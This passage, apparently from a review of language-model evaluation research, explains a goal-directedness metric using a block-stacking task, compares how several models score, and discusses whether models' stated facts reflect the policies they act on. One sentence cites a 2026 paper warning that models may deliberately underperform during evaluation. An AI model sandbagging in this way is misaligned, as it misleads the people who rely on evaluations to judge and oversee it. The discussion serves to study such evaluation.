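These studies look at one decision at a time. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities over a whole task. They define *goal-directedness* as

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

where R is the model's return, R₀ is the return from acting at random, and R* is the best return possible for an agent with the model's capabilities. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, even if it did badly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

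In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues first ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated agent's average 16.8 cm and the model's average 16.2 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

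Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all since superseded. None clearly reached full goal-directedness on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then continued without doing so.

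The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. The score also differed from ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but when it also had to choose the arrangement, it built no better than the other models. Encouraging prompts improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results, but not to the level its measured abilities would allow.

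A model can score low even when it is pursuing a goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring blocks repeatedly. A model that gave some weight to brevity could be acting optimally for its own mixture of goals and still score below 1. The measure also assumes that the model knows how to combine the separate skills, and that it tries at least as hard on the short tests as on the full task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that models may even underperform deliberately during evaluation.

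### Whether stating a fact amounts to having learned a policy

To choose an action, an agent needs facts about its situation, a goal or rule, and some way of combining them. The repair in code supplied the rule and applied it, so its success shows only that the systems had the facts. Clef, another of the 17 systems, gave answers that led to the correct action every time when the program applied the rules, but it made mistakes in at least 13% of cases when it had to apply them itself to a list of the correct facts.

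There is a stronger case that JEV has learned the right policy for these tasks. Adding its own answers to the record raised its accuracy from 79.1% to 96.8%, even though it could already work out everything in those answers from the record. The change brought out an ability that JEV already had, as removing the lick tube did for the mice. The case would be much weaker for the household tasks, where JEV often could not name the next step.

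Whether JEV's original errors count as failures of execution depends on how much computation the observer allows. JEV had all the information it needed, but combining it took several steps, and JEV has to choose in one. Similarly, an observer could say that the chess player who runs out of time has learned to play well but needs longer, or that she has not learned to play well at this speed. Reporting JEV's accuracy with and without the extra step avoids choosing between these descriptions.

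Questions can also help an agent. For example, asking whether a door is locked draws its attention to the door. Li and colleagues checked for this by showing the systems the factual questions without answers. In ordinary situations, the questions alone gave many systems most of the improvement they got from seeing their own answers. A correct answer may therefore show what an agent can work out when asked, rather than what it had worked out when it acted.

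Agents can also act well without being able to state the relevant facts. The six most accurate systems chose correctly in 62–70% of situations where they got at least one fact wrong. In the household tasks, GPT-6.1 chose the correct action 95.3% of the time but named the sub-goal that Li and colleagues had marked as correct only 35.2% of the time. An observer who relied on its answers about sub-goals would have greatly underestimated how well it chose actions.
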